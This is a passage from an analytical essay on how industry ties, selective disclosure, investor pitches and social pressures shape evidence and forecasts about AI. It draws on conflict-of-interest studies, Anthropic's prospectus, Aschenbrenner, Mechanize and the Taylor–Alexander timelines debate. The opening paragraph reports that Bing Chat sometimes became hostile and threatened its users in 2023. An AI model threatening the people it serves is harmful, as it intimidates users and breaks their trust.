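*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives an early example. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft worked on fixing the problem but never published a report on its cause. Other researchers could study the conversations users posted, but not the decisions that had produced them. Microsoft may have wanted to protect trade secrets or simply to move on. Either way, people trying to prevent similar behaviour in other models had less evidence to work with.

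Selection can also make a product look better than it is. Suppose a new model is only as good as the old one, and the company compares them on 20 noisy tests. The new model will score higher on about ten by luck, and a launch announcement that lists only those ten will look impressive. A safety group could mislead people in the other direction by reading 1,000 conversations with the model and publishing only the three most frightening.

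Research on social media offers more detailed cases, because social media companies have controlled their data for longer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* discusses a study by Facebook employees, which found that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. The company banned them in response to a rise in hate speech during protests in 2020. Hate speech also peaked and then declined on other platforms, so it might have fallen on Facebook without the bans. The paper's authors also knew of no published Facebook research on measures that had failed. They suspect that the company had tried other measures first, but they can't check.

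The paper also compares how strictly Meta and its academic partners tested for good and bad effects. Meta researchers counted a benefit to users' well-being as statistically significant at a threshold of 0.1. A later study of the 2020 American election found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a *p*-value of 0.015 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.076 after. The researchers called this result not significant, though it would have passed the 0.1 threshold. This is weaker evidence of a double standard than it may seem, because the studies came out 14 years apart and correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice. But it shows how a reasonable choice of method can determine whether readers hear of an effect.

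Academics who use a company's data can inherit problems they don't know about. In a programme called Social Science One, researchers waited almost two years for data from Facebook. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences the company had identified. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* says there is no sign that this was deliberate. The researchers had done nothing wrong, but their conclusions were based on a skewed sample.

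Meta later worked with academics to study its effects on the 2020 election. The two academics who led the project already had ties to the company, which also had to approve every experimental design. An independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Meta may simply have wanted to protect the election, but the editors and reviewers of the first papers didn't know that the researchers had studied the platform when it had unusually little harmful content.

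A company can also narrow a research topic by choosing which data to provide. In another Meta project, four outside teams will receive data about teenagers' use of its platforms, but they may not ask which posts the teenagers saw or shared. Privacy is an obvious reason for such a limit, but it also prevents the teams from making a comparison that Meta made in its own research. Meta found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. An AI company would leave a similar gap if it told researchers how long people spend with a chatbot but not what they discuss.

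Free early access to an AI model raises the same problem. The company decides who gets access, to which version and for how long. A researcher who accepts may write a careful and honest report on that version without learning that an earlier one failed the same test. The researcher may also hesitate to ask awkward questions for fear of losing early access to the next model, but even without that fear they could report only on what they had seen.

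### What people hear from friends

Some of the most influential evidence about AI is never published. People who study AI companies may share an office building with company staff, have worked with them before or be close friends with them. Outside evaluators such as METR also have to talk to company staff for their work. Both groups hear claims like "the next model is a huge step forward", often in confidence, and have no way to check them.

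The value of such a remark depends on what the friend would have said otherwise. Suppose company staff would call the next model a huge step forward 90% of the time if it was one, and 60% of the time if it wasn't, because people get excited about their own projects. The remark has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a listener who started at 50% should move to 60%. If the friend readily admits to disappointments and would have said the same of an ordinary model 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.5 and the listener should reach about 82%.

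Hearing the same thing from several friends can create false confidence. Five friends who each make the weaker remark may provide little more evidence than one if they all watched the same demonstration and talked about it over lunch. Treating their remarks as independent would mean multiplying 1.5 by itself five times, which gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. The same double counting makes the simulated propagandist stronger, and it can happen without anyone intending it. A listener who has promised to keep the details secret may then tell others that "people at the labs" expect rapid progress, and those people will find it even harder to trace the claim to its source.

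Private information can still be very good evidence, and an outsider who ignored everything staff said would miss advances. Outsiders' social circles can be one-sided too. A professor whose colleagues all think AI is overrated will hear about its embarrassing failures and may never meet anyone who uses the latest models all day.

### How many researchers have industry ties

Bosten and Kleinberg measured how often people with company ties write papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. They extracted the authors' affiliations from 58,687 papers published between 2000 and 2024 and labelled them automatically, looking for abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH" and company names such as Meta and OpenAI. They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author had a company affiliation.

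By this measure, about 28% of the papers had a conflict. The proportion stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, and 18% at workshops. In about nine in ten of the papers with a conflict, the company authors had co-authors from elsewhere, which means many academics worked directly with company staff.

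Bosten and Kleinberg do not infer that these papers are biased. They cite evidence from medicine that industry funding is associated with favourable results, but say the consequences for language research are still unknown. They also accept that others might define a conflict differently. Since their method misses shareholdings and other hidden interests, it mainly measures how much companies take part in the field.

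Gnewuch and Ruas, who counted acknowledged funding instead of affiliations, found that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They also found that about 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with no acknowledged funding. By these figures, industry-funded papers made up about 10% of all papers but roughly 30% of the highly cited ones. A student who reads only the most famous papers will see much more industry-funded work than one who picks papers at random. This skews the student's sample towards questions that companies wanted to fund, though the famous papers may well be better, since companies can pay for large experiments and hire excellent researchers.

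*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found a similar difference in attention among 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. A paper had an industry tie if an author had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years. Papers with ties got about twice as much attention as the others, counting citations, news stories and policy documents. The researchers found ties in 49% of the papers, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%.

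The researchers also looked at the people who decide what gets published. Among 80 academic editors, 34% had ties to these companies, as did about 30% of the 82 peer reviewers whose names were public. Assuming anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate as named ones, the researchers estimated that only about one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with such ties.

That estimate is easy to overstate. Somebody who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee four years ago can count as having a tie, even if the company had no influence on their later work, and reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. But the public records also missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that other public sources would have revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Ties are also hard to avoid. The paper's own authors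 disclosed that Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences, and that a research centre two of them belong to had received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

Industry ties were most common in research on why people share misinformation and least common in research on how platforms' structure affects what spreads. This fits the worry that companies prefer questions about users to questions about products. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had changed scientists' priorities or supported scientists whose priorities already suited them. They also compared only broad topics, so the pattern is weak evidence about whether any particular finding was wrong.

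*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that if companies hold back evidence, a government that refuses to act without strong evidence rewards them for doing so. The paper also points out that evidence can be skewed even when industry plays no part. For example, it is easier to test whether a chatbot insults a group of people than whether it subtly associates them with worse jobs, so researchers may know more about the first problem even if the second does more harm. The paper recommends that governments start with rules that make more information available.

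This is a sensible response to missing evidence, but unpublished results might be reassuring, and a regulator who assumed otherwise could make expensive mistakes. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds. The paper accuses another article's authors of hiding industry roles, but that article also called for incident reporting, monitoring and independent testing of AI. A note added to the article after publication said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not name the affiliations, so the paper maintains its complaint.

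### Chomsky's reply to Andrew Marr

People often answer suggestions of bias by saying, truthfully, that nobody tells them what to think. The linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky responded to this in a 1996 interview on the BBC2 programme *The Big Idea*. Sinclair, in *Uncovering the ignorance of the BBC's big beasts*, describes the interview as a well-known television moment for many on the left.

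Chomsky was explaining the "propaganda model", which he had developed with the economist Edward Herman. They argued that news passes through five filters before it reaches the public: owners' pursuit of profit, dependence on advertisers, reliance on official sources, organised complaints from powerful groups, and a shared ideology such as anti-communism. The interviewer, the British journalist Andrew Marr, objected that he knew plenty of argumentative and difficult reporters. He also asked how Chomsky could know that Marr was censoring himself.

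Chomsky said he was not accusing Marr of censoring himself and was sure Marr believed everything he said, but added that "if you believe something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting". Chomsky (1997) made the same argument at greater length in *What Makes Mainstream Media Mainstream*. Journalists who say they write whatever they like are telling the truth, he wrote, but they would not have reached their positions without first showing that nobody needed to tell them what to write.

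A researcher's sincerity is weak evidence of independence. A safety researcher at an AI company who says "nobody has ever told me what to conclude" is probably right. But the researcher would be just as likely to say so if the company had hired only people who already agreed with it, so the statement is almost no evidence about whether the company hired that way.

The same reasoning also limits what Chomsky's reply can prove, because the reply applies to almost anyone with a job, and employers can select people for being right as well as for holding convenient views. A campaign to halt AI development would not have hired someone who thought AI was harmless, and a geology department would not employ someone who thought the Earth was flat.

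Chomsky's theory is also hard to refute. He predicted that universities and the media would keep it out of discussion, because people who wanted to discuss it would not have reached senior positions there. The theory is therefore supported if journalists ignore it, and seems to be supported even if they attack it. Lang and Lang (2004), in *Noam Chomsky and the Manufacture of Consent for American Foreign Policy*, quote a passage in which he predicted that the media would ignore or bitterly condemn studies like his. They accept that the filters exist and that American media often treated the country's friends and enemies differently. But they object that Chomsky chose his examples to make a political point and gave too little information about how he sampled the coverage.

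In their *Reply to Kurt and Gladys Engel Lang*, Herman and Chomsky (2004) rejected part of this critique, calling the Langs' account of Chomsky's views on state authority and violence "completely erroneous". Other supporters say the model can be tested. Klaehn, Broudy and colleagues (2018), in *Media Theory, Public Relevance and the Propaganda Model Today*, call it one of the most widely tested models of media performance in the social sciences. Researchers usually test it by using information about who owns and pays for the media to predict how they will cover an event, and then checking the coverage. A successful prediction is evidence that coverage is slanted, but doesn't show that hiring agreeable journalists caused the slant. Supporters disagree about whether researchers need to observe the filters at work, which Klaehn, Godler and colleagues (2018) debate in *The Propaganda Model and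 Black Boxes?*.

A more direct test would record what people believed when they applied for a job, then follow those whom the employer hired, rejected and promoted. This would also separate two ideas that Chomsky treats as one. He says that institutions weed out people who think differently, and that those who stay absorb the institution's attitudes. If institutions weed people out, new staff will already agree with their employer when they arrive, whereas absorption would bring them into agreement over the following years.

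A recent argument about AI has a similar weakness. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that even the industry's critics help it by debating the questions that suit it, such as what AI really is or how safe it is. They call these questions "decoys" that draw attention away from who is gaining money and power. For example, they say that from 2023 many academics and charities had to present their work as about AI, or against it, to get funding. This plausibly explains how people with no industry money can come to share the industry's priorities. But if praise, technical criticism and proposals for regulation can all count as helping AI companies, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a critic was independent. Some of the "decoys" also matter in their own right, since an unsafe model can hurt people whoever profits from it.

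### Telling paid speech from steered belief

Imagining a change in one part of a person's situation makes their view easier to explain. Suppose a consultant to an AI company says that its latest model is safe. Depending on why she says so, she might stop saying it if the company no longer paid her, if she saw the test results it had left out, or if she moved to a workplace where most people disagreed.

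| Why she says the model is safe | If the payment stops | If she sees the missing results | If she changes colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays her to say it, and she privately disagrees | She stops saying it | She keeps saying it while the money lasts | She keeps saying it while the money lasts |
| She has seen only the favourable results | No change | She changes her mind | No change, unless they show her the other results |
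| She has absorbed her colleagues' assumptions | No change | She may explain the results away | She gradually changes her mind |
| She already believed it, which is why the company hired her | No change | It depends on how strong the results are | Probably little change |

The first row is the only case in which she says something she doesn't believe. Calling her dishonest in the other cases would be wrong, and would probably make her less willing to look at the missing results.

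The first test is harder to interpret when a researcher owns shares. If the shares have biased her judgement, she sincerely believes what she says and may keep believing it for years after selling them. People remember their conclusions better than how they reached them, and few enjoy admitting they were wrong. So even if someone's view stays the same after a payment ends, the payment may have influenced it.

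When Brundage left OpenAI, he gave up his salary, his access to inside information and daily contact with his colleagues all at once. If his views had then changed, nobody could have told which of these was responsible. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would be informative but would have the same problem, because new employees gain a salary, better information and new colleagues at the same time.

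Some events come closer to isolating the effect of money or of colleagues. An employee who sells all their shares but stays in the same job has changed little besides their financial stake. A researcher who moves from an office full of company staff to one full of sceptics, but keeps the same grant and data, has mostly changed colleagues. Single cases prove little, because people often sell or move when they are already having doubts. Researchers would need many such cases, with a record of what each person believed beforehand.

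Supplying missing evidence and seeing whether people change their minds is usually the easiest test to run, since nobody has to leave a job or give up money. When Epoch AI published its own, much lower FrontierMath score for o3, people who had relied on OpenAI's figure could revise their opinion of the model that same day. Anyone who did so had probably lacked information. But some people may have had a good reason to keep their opinion, such as the differences between the two tests, so keeping it is not enough to show that money or friendship influenced them.

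## Investor pitches and the assumptions forecasters borrow

Forecasters can pick up an AI company's assumptions even without personal ties to it, because companies announce them in investor pitches, which describe the company's future to persuade people to put money in. Suppose a company tells investors that AI will soon do most office work, and that it will spend $100 billion on computers to get there. Newspapers report both claims, and analysts start judging AI by how much office work it can do. A forecaster who needs to know how fast computing power will grow has no better figure than the $100 billion, so they use it and predict very powerful AI by 2030. The company then cites that forecast in its next pitch.

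Everyone involved may be sincere, but the forecast partly repeats the company's own plans. An investor who treated the pitch and the forecast as independent evidence would count the same claim twice.

### Why investors act on promises

New technologies often need money years before anyone can show that they work. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown and colleagues argue that promises about a technology help create it by attracting funding and giving scattered researchers a common goal. A promise can also become a target. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly the number of transistors on a chip was doubling. Chip makers then planned their products around it, which helped make it true.

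The sociologist Jens Beckert calls beliefs of this kind "fictional expectations" in *Imagined Futures* (2016), though he doesn't mean that they are false. Nobody can calculate the odds that a truly new product will succeed, so investors settle on a believable story about the future and act as if it were true.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, is more critical, arguing that venture capital depends on hype. Suppose a fund buys a stake in a startup for $100 million and sells it three years later for $500 million because new investors like the startup's plans. The fund has made $400 million even if the startup has never made a profit. The fund therefore needs a convincing story for the next buyer sooner than it needs a working product.

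Whittaker's argument explains why pitches are so bold, but it can't show that a particular promise is false. Whoever holds the shares when a promise fails will lose money, so buyers have some reason to check. Google has paid for much of its AI research with advertising profits, yet its researchers make bold predictions too.

### Anthropic's pitches in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck from Anthropic, which had raised $704 million the previous year. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), the company wanted $5 billion over two years to challenge OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries. It planned to spend $1 billion on a model called "Claude-Next", which would be ten times more powerful than existing models and take about 10²⁵ operations to train. Anthropic told investors that such models could "begin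 to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

A forecaster estimating how fast training compute is growing could reasonably borrow the deck's figure of 10²⁵ operations and ignore the rest, including "ten times more powerful", which has no agreed meaning. The prediction that rivals could never catch up has done badly so far. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, before releasing a model he considered the best available.

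In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the legal document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The company estimated that knowledge workers had produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* treats this as Anthropic's total addressable market, the most it could earn if it captured all the demand. SpaceX had claimed a record total addressable market of $28.5 trillion earlier in 2026.

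Anthropic said only that AI could make these workers much more productive, and never called its figure a "total addressable market." Investors had already gone further. In August, Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) quoted Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC, who said the market for a product that can do a whole job is "essentially the labor market for that work output."

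The value of the work is a poor guide to what an AI company could charge for it. Suppose a business pays a lawyer $1,000 to review a contract, and an AI system can do it equally well for $20. The AI company earns $20, and competitors may force it to charge less. If AI did all $40 trillion of knowledge work and prices fell by the same proportion, the AI industry would earn $800 billion a year, unless lower prices led customers to buy much more.

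Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* points out that a huge market also makes ambitious targets look small. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, econjared calculates that Anthropic would need $519 billion in annual revenue by 2031 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. That is more than 14 times Google's inflation-adjusted revenue five years after it went public, but only 1.3% of a $40 trillion market.

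Even sceptics can adopt a company's categories. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*, an investment newsletter's analysis, argues that investors should judge Anthropic by its progress in knowledge work because that is its main opportunity. It finds the prospectus's examples impressive in software and life sciences but weak elsewhere. This is a sensible way to test the pitch, but it leaves out other ways AI could matter, such as by making scientific discoveries that nobody now earns a wage for.

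The prospectus also cited the research firm IDC, which had estimated that AI would add a total of $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031. Anthropic said it believed the impact could be even greater. For comparison, the world's output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

In an earlier estimate, from 2024, IDC said that every new dollar businesses spent on AI in 2030 would generate $4.60 in the global economy. A method like this calculates expected benefits from expected spending. If businesses plan to spend more because AI companies have promised great results, those promises increase the forecast, which can then help the companies raise money. IDC's figures don't show how much of the expected spending results from such promises, and many businesses have probably decided to spend more after trying the products.

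### What forecasters borrow

Forecasts of powerful AI usually need an assumption about spending, because money buys the computers that train the models. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an example. According to *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay written in response, the scenario had OpenAI's value reaching $1 trillion about a year later and investment in data centres reaching half a trillion dollars a year, even though OpenAI's revenue would be only $26 billion.

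The essay called this unrealistic and argued that investors were treating AI as a valuable but ordinary technology. OpenAI was worth about $260 billion and Anthropic about $61.5 billion, though OpenAI did not seem four times as likely to build AGI. The gap in value made more sense if investors were betting on which company would become the next Facebook. The essay predicted that investors would demand profits within 12 to 18 months, which would push the companies towards customer service software and away from AI that could do AI research.

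The scenario's assumptions about investors have held up better. The stock market valued Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, and the company had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of that year. The essay also distinguished too sharply between useful products and research tools, because a developer can sell a model that writes good code to businesses and also use it to build the next model.

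A borrowed assumption can be right, and a forecaster can check how firm it is. A company can abandon a spending plan on a slide for free, but breaking a signed contract may be very expensive. Anthropic's amended prospectus listed $895 billion in commitments through 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth. Mint reports that Google and Amazon will each receive around $110 billion, mostly under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is due to receive $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice, so a forecaster should trust that figure less than the Google and Amazon figures.

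Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. If investors believe its pitch, those shares can rise in value and Anthropic can have more money to spend on Google's and Amazon's computers. Even a binding contract depends on the buyer's ability to pay. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and its share of the public offering added about $79 billion. Together these would cover less than half of what it owes by the end of 2030, and customers or new investors will have to supply the rest.

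### How investors' beliefs can change the date

Astronomers can't bring an eclipse forward by predicting it, but a forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives if investors act on it. Suppose a milestone needs 27 times as much computing power as the best AI uses today. If computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

log 27 / log *g*.

Growth of 3 times a year reaches the milestone in 3 years, and growth of 1.5 times a year takes about 8.

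Money from investors can let a company's computing power grow faster than falling prices alone would allow. If the price of computing falls by a third each year, a company with a fixed budget can buy 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. To buy 3 times as much, it has to double its spending every year, so after three years it is spending eight times as much as at the start. Investors will fund that only if they expect a remarkable result.

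Better training methods make money matter less. Suppose that researchers also find ways to get three times as much out of the same computers each year:

| Spending on computing | Years to the milestone | Years if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Doubles for one year, then stays flat | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Stays flat | 8.1 | 2.2 |

Investors' enthusiasm brings the milestone forward by five years if methods don't improve, but by only about eight months if they do. People who disagree about how much AI progress depends on raw computing power should therefore also disagree about how far a stock market crash would push back their timelines. The table somewhat understates the effect of money, because researchers also need computers to test new methods.

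A successful forecast is harder to interpret if it helped raise money. If a forecaster says "AGI by 2029" and investors believe it, the prediction may come true partly because it attracted funding, which would not show that the forecaster had judged the difficulty correctly. But doubling the budget might achieve very little if the milestone required a discovery that nobody knew how to make.

The same process works in reverse. If enough investors believe that AI is a bubble, spending will fall and progress will slow, which will make the sceptics look wiser than they were. *Finance and AI Timelines* predicted that a recession or falling share prices would have this effect. A reader replied that Google had recently become a leader in the field while earning ordinary profits, so a crash might shift research to large technology companies without stopping it.

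Warnings about AI can attract investment to it too. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argues that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow it down but sped it up instead. If he is right, a forecast can help companies raise money even when its author would hate that result. Marcus also thinks the warnings were badly wrong about the dates, but that is a separate claim, since an accurate warning could attract just as much money.

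A forecaster can deal with much of this problem by giving several dates, each tied to an assumption about spending. A forecast such as "2029 if spending keeps doubling, 2034 if it stays flat" shows readers which part depends on investors, and the forecaster doesn't have to predict investor sentiment.

### Forecasters who became founders and investors

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He reasoned that the computing power used in training and the efficiency of training methods had each been growing roughly threefold a year, and he saw no good reason for this to stop before 2027. He also expected companies to be building a trillion-dollar computing cluster by the end of the decade.

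Aschenbrenner disclosed on the essay's website that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion.

He therefore gains if other investors accept his forecast and buy the shares he holds. He also loses money if he is wrong about the companies, so he has a reason to be careful that most essayists don't have. But the fund's profits would mainly be evidence about his forecast of spending, not his forecast of AGI, because it could make a fortune from a boom in chips and power stations even if AGI took another thirty years.

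Ten months after the essay, three people from Epoch AI started the company Mechanize. Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). The other two founders were Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who later defended Cotra's late date for rapid economic growth. Mechanize said it would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". It put the market at about $18 trillion a year in wages in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

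LatestLY lists Mechanize's backers as Friedman, Gross, Patrick Collison, Google's Jeff Dean, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. Three of them had also backed Aschenbrenner's fund. Someone who heard Aschenbrenner and Mechanize both describe AI as an enormous economic opportunity might not realise that the two share investors.

But the two ventures disagreed sharply about dates. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive by 2027, while Mechanize's founders thought automating all work could take 10 to 30 years, according to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, which draws on a New York Times interview. Full automation is harder than AGI under most definitions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Investors evidently don't insist on a near date if the market is large enough.

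In Mechanize's case the ideas also seem to have moved from research to the pitch. In 2023, well before they sought investment in the idea, Erdil and Besiroglu published a review of the arguments that AI automation could cause explosive economic growth. The founders had also been publicly sceptical of some of AI's dangers for some time. This makes it less likely that money changed their minds, though people sometimes think about starting a company long before they do it.

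The launch angered many people who worried about AI risk. Some feared that AI researchers would stop talking freely to forecasters who might use what they learned to start a company. An Epoch AI employee replied that people will naturally use what they learn for purposes they think are good, and that hiring only committed safety advocates would create an intellectual bubble. Both worries are reasonable. Forecasters who may later start companies have a possible stake that disclosure forms would not normally record, but a rule against hiring them would make the field less varied.

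### Jessica Taylor's "scam" and Scott Alexander's reply

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in the essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that social and financial pressures were distorting estimates of when AGI would arrive, especially towards early dates. A project looks more valuable if it might succeed soon, so people who are optimistic about their own work tend to get more funding.

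Taylor's main precedent was the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme that began in 1982 and spent about $400 million trying to build intelligent computers. Fear of the project led US companies to form a research consortium and the Defense Department to begin its own large AI programme. By 1992 the Japanese project had missed many of its goals, although it had produced working prototypes with up to 1,000 processors. Some American computer scientists then admitted privately to The New York Times that their colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government money.

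Taylor saw the same pattern in arguments that a responsible group must build AGI quickly before a rival does. Taylor also described an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would speed up AGI. Outsiders could not check such a claim. Taylor accepted that a few researchers might have private evidence and that most people involved were not consciously lying, but still wrote that the public was being "duped into believing a lie".

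The Fifth Generation project is a better precedent for exaggerated threats than for exaggerated AGI timelines. In a study for Open Philanthropy on the history of AI predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful programs for narrow tasks. The boldest predictions about human-level AI came from the 1950s and 1960s, and later writers had often exaggerated them. Open Philanthropy had already made AI a priority, so it may have welcomed a finding that past hype was no reason to dismiss the subject.

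The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, raised several objections in the comments on Taylor's essay. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines. But most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, and he didn't think they had taken their dates from industry, so companies' bad reasons for expecting AGI soon would not undermine any good reasons these people had.

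He also thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressures in the opposite direction. Another reader said that researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, worried that hype would cause another collapse and regarded late dates as more respectable. If people would find stories of bias whether timelines were too early or too late, the stories have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

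Taylor answered that an essay about bias towards late dates would not be equally convincing, and that a court doesn't refuse to hear one side's case because the other side could also make one. But a court hears both sides before it decides, so this doesn't answer Alexander's request for a comparison. Another participant weakened Alexander's point about nonprofits by pointing out that they and universities also profit from alarm, because people seek their advice about dangerous new technologies.

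Taylor and Alexander also disagreed about whether to call honest but unconsciously biased reasoning a "lie" or a "scam". Alexander objected to both words, and soon wrote another essay, *Against Lie Inflation*, arguing that "lie" would lose its use if it covered ordinary bias. He was right, because Taylor's essay describes motivated reasoning and selection, and the word "scam" leads readers to look for a culprit.

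The essay's technical assumptions have held up poorly since 2019. Taylor saw little merit in the technical case for AGI soon and cited Marcus's argument that deep learning, the dominant approach to AI, lacked the means to reason logically. Deep learning systems have since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One reader returned to the discussion six years later, admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and said that AI's boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

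But the essay's claim about incentives may still be true. A company can exaggerate a real trend, and the rewards for doing so have grown. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, several hundred times what the Fifth Generation project spent. The 20-year window that Taylor questioned doesn't end until 2039, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still put their median date for a demanding version of AGI at 2050.

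Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. If many were afraid to tell their colleagues that AGI was far away and few were afraid to say that it was close, Taylor's case would be much stronger. Researchers could answer anonymously, and nobody would have to guess at their motives.

### Forecasts that don't fit the pattern

Founders who raise money don't always forecast early dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil, a founder of an automation company, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who runs a nonprofit and wants to slow AI down, put the chance above 50%.

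A determined critic could still attribute Erdil's date of 2040 to money. Mechanize said at its launch that current models were unreliable and could not carry out long plans, and it sells training environments meant to fix those problems. If AI were about to automate everything without help, customers would need Mechanize less. The company therefore benefits from a forecast that the market will be huge but is still some way off.

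This explanation is weak because the critic could just as easily have explained a 2028 date by saying that it would excite investors. Erdil's date also falls within the 10 to 30 years that the founders gave after the launch, so there is little sign that a growing stake has changed it. The case counts against a simple rule that founders predict early dates, but it doesn't show that Erdil's judgement is free of the company's influence.

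The same rule is hard to apply to Patel. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 but recalled spending the previous year and a half arguing that AI models' inability to learn on the job made them less productive. That period began around when Mechanize announced Patel as an investor. Despite the investment, Patel argued publicly that AI was less useful than many people claimed, although Mechanize was saying much the same.

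Google DeepMind's statements in autumn 2026 show how much a forecaster's premise can depend on which statement they borrow. As Zvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company warned that it could lose to rivals if it failed to do so. Forecasts of very rapid progress often assume that this plan will work. But in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually good result to more computing power and organisational investment.

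In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His statement is compatible with the October report, so the difference between them doesn't have to mean that the report was for regulators and the interview was for investors. Suppose each new advance takes 25% more research than the last, and AI makes researchers 25% more productive each year. Progress would continue at the same speed, so the company could truthfully report no acceleration and also truthfully say that progress would have slowed without AI.

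A forecaster who relied only on the November remark might assume that AI research was already speeding up, while one who relied only on the October report might assume that AI was contributing little. Both would be wrong if research is getting harder. To test these assumptions, they would need to know how quickly Google DeepMind's researchers make progress with and without AI, which neither statement measured.

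## Do funding and employment predict findings and forecasts?

A funding effect is a statistical link between who paid for a study and what it concluded. Medicine has the best evidence of one, because most drug trials name their funder and are similar enough for researchers to compare thousands of them. AI papers are harder to compare because they don't share a common result to count. One may test a model on mathematics problems, for example, while another estimates job losses. Forecasts are the nearest substitute, since researchers can ask people with different employers the same question and later check who was right.

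### Drug and device trials

Researchers usually look for a funding effect by choosing a type of drug, grouping its trials by funder, and counting how many in each group favoured the drug, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, brought together 75 such papers, covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

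Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other trials found that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturer's trials would. The manufacturer's trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall (1.19 to 1.51).

Lundh and colleagues checked whether bad methods could explain the gap. The companies' trials were no worse at assigning patients randomly, following them up or reporting all the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got the treatment. Checking a company's trial for the standard flaws would therefore usually not reveal what produced the gap.

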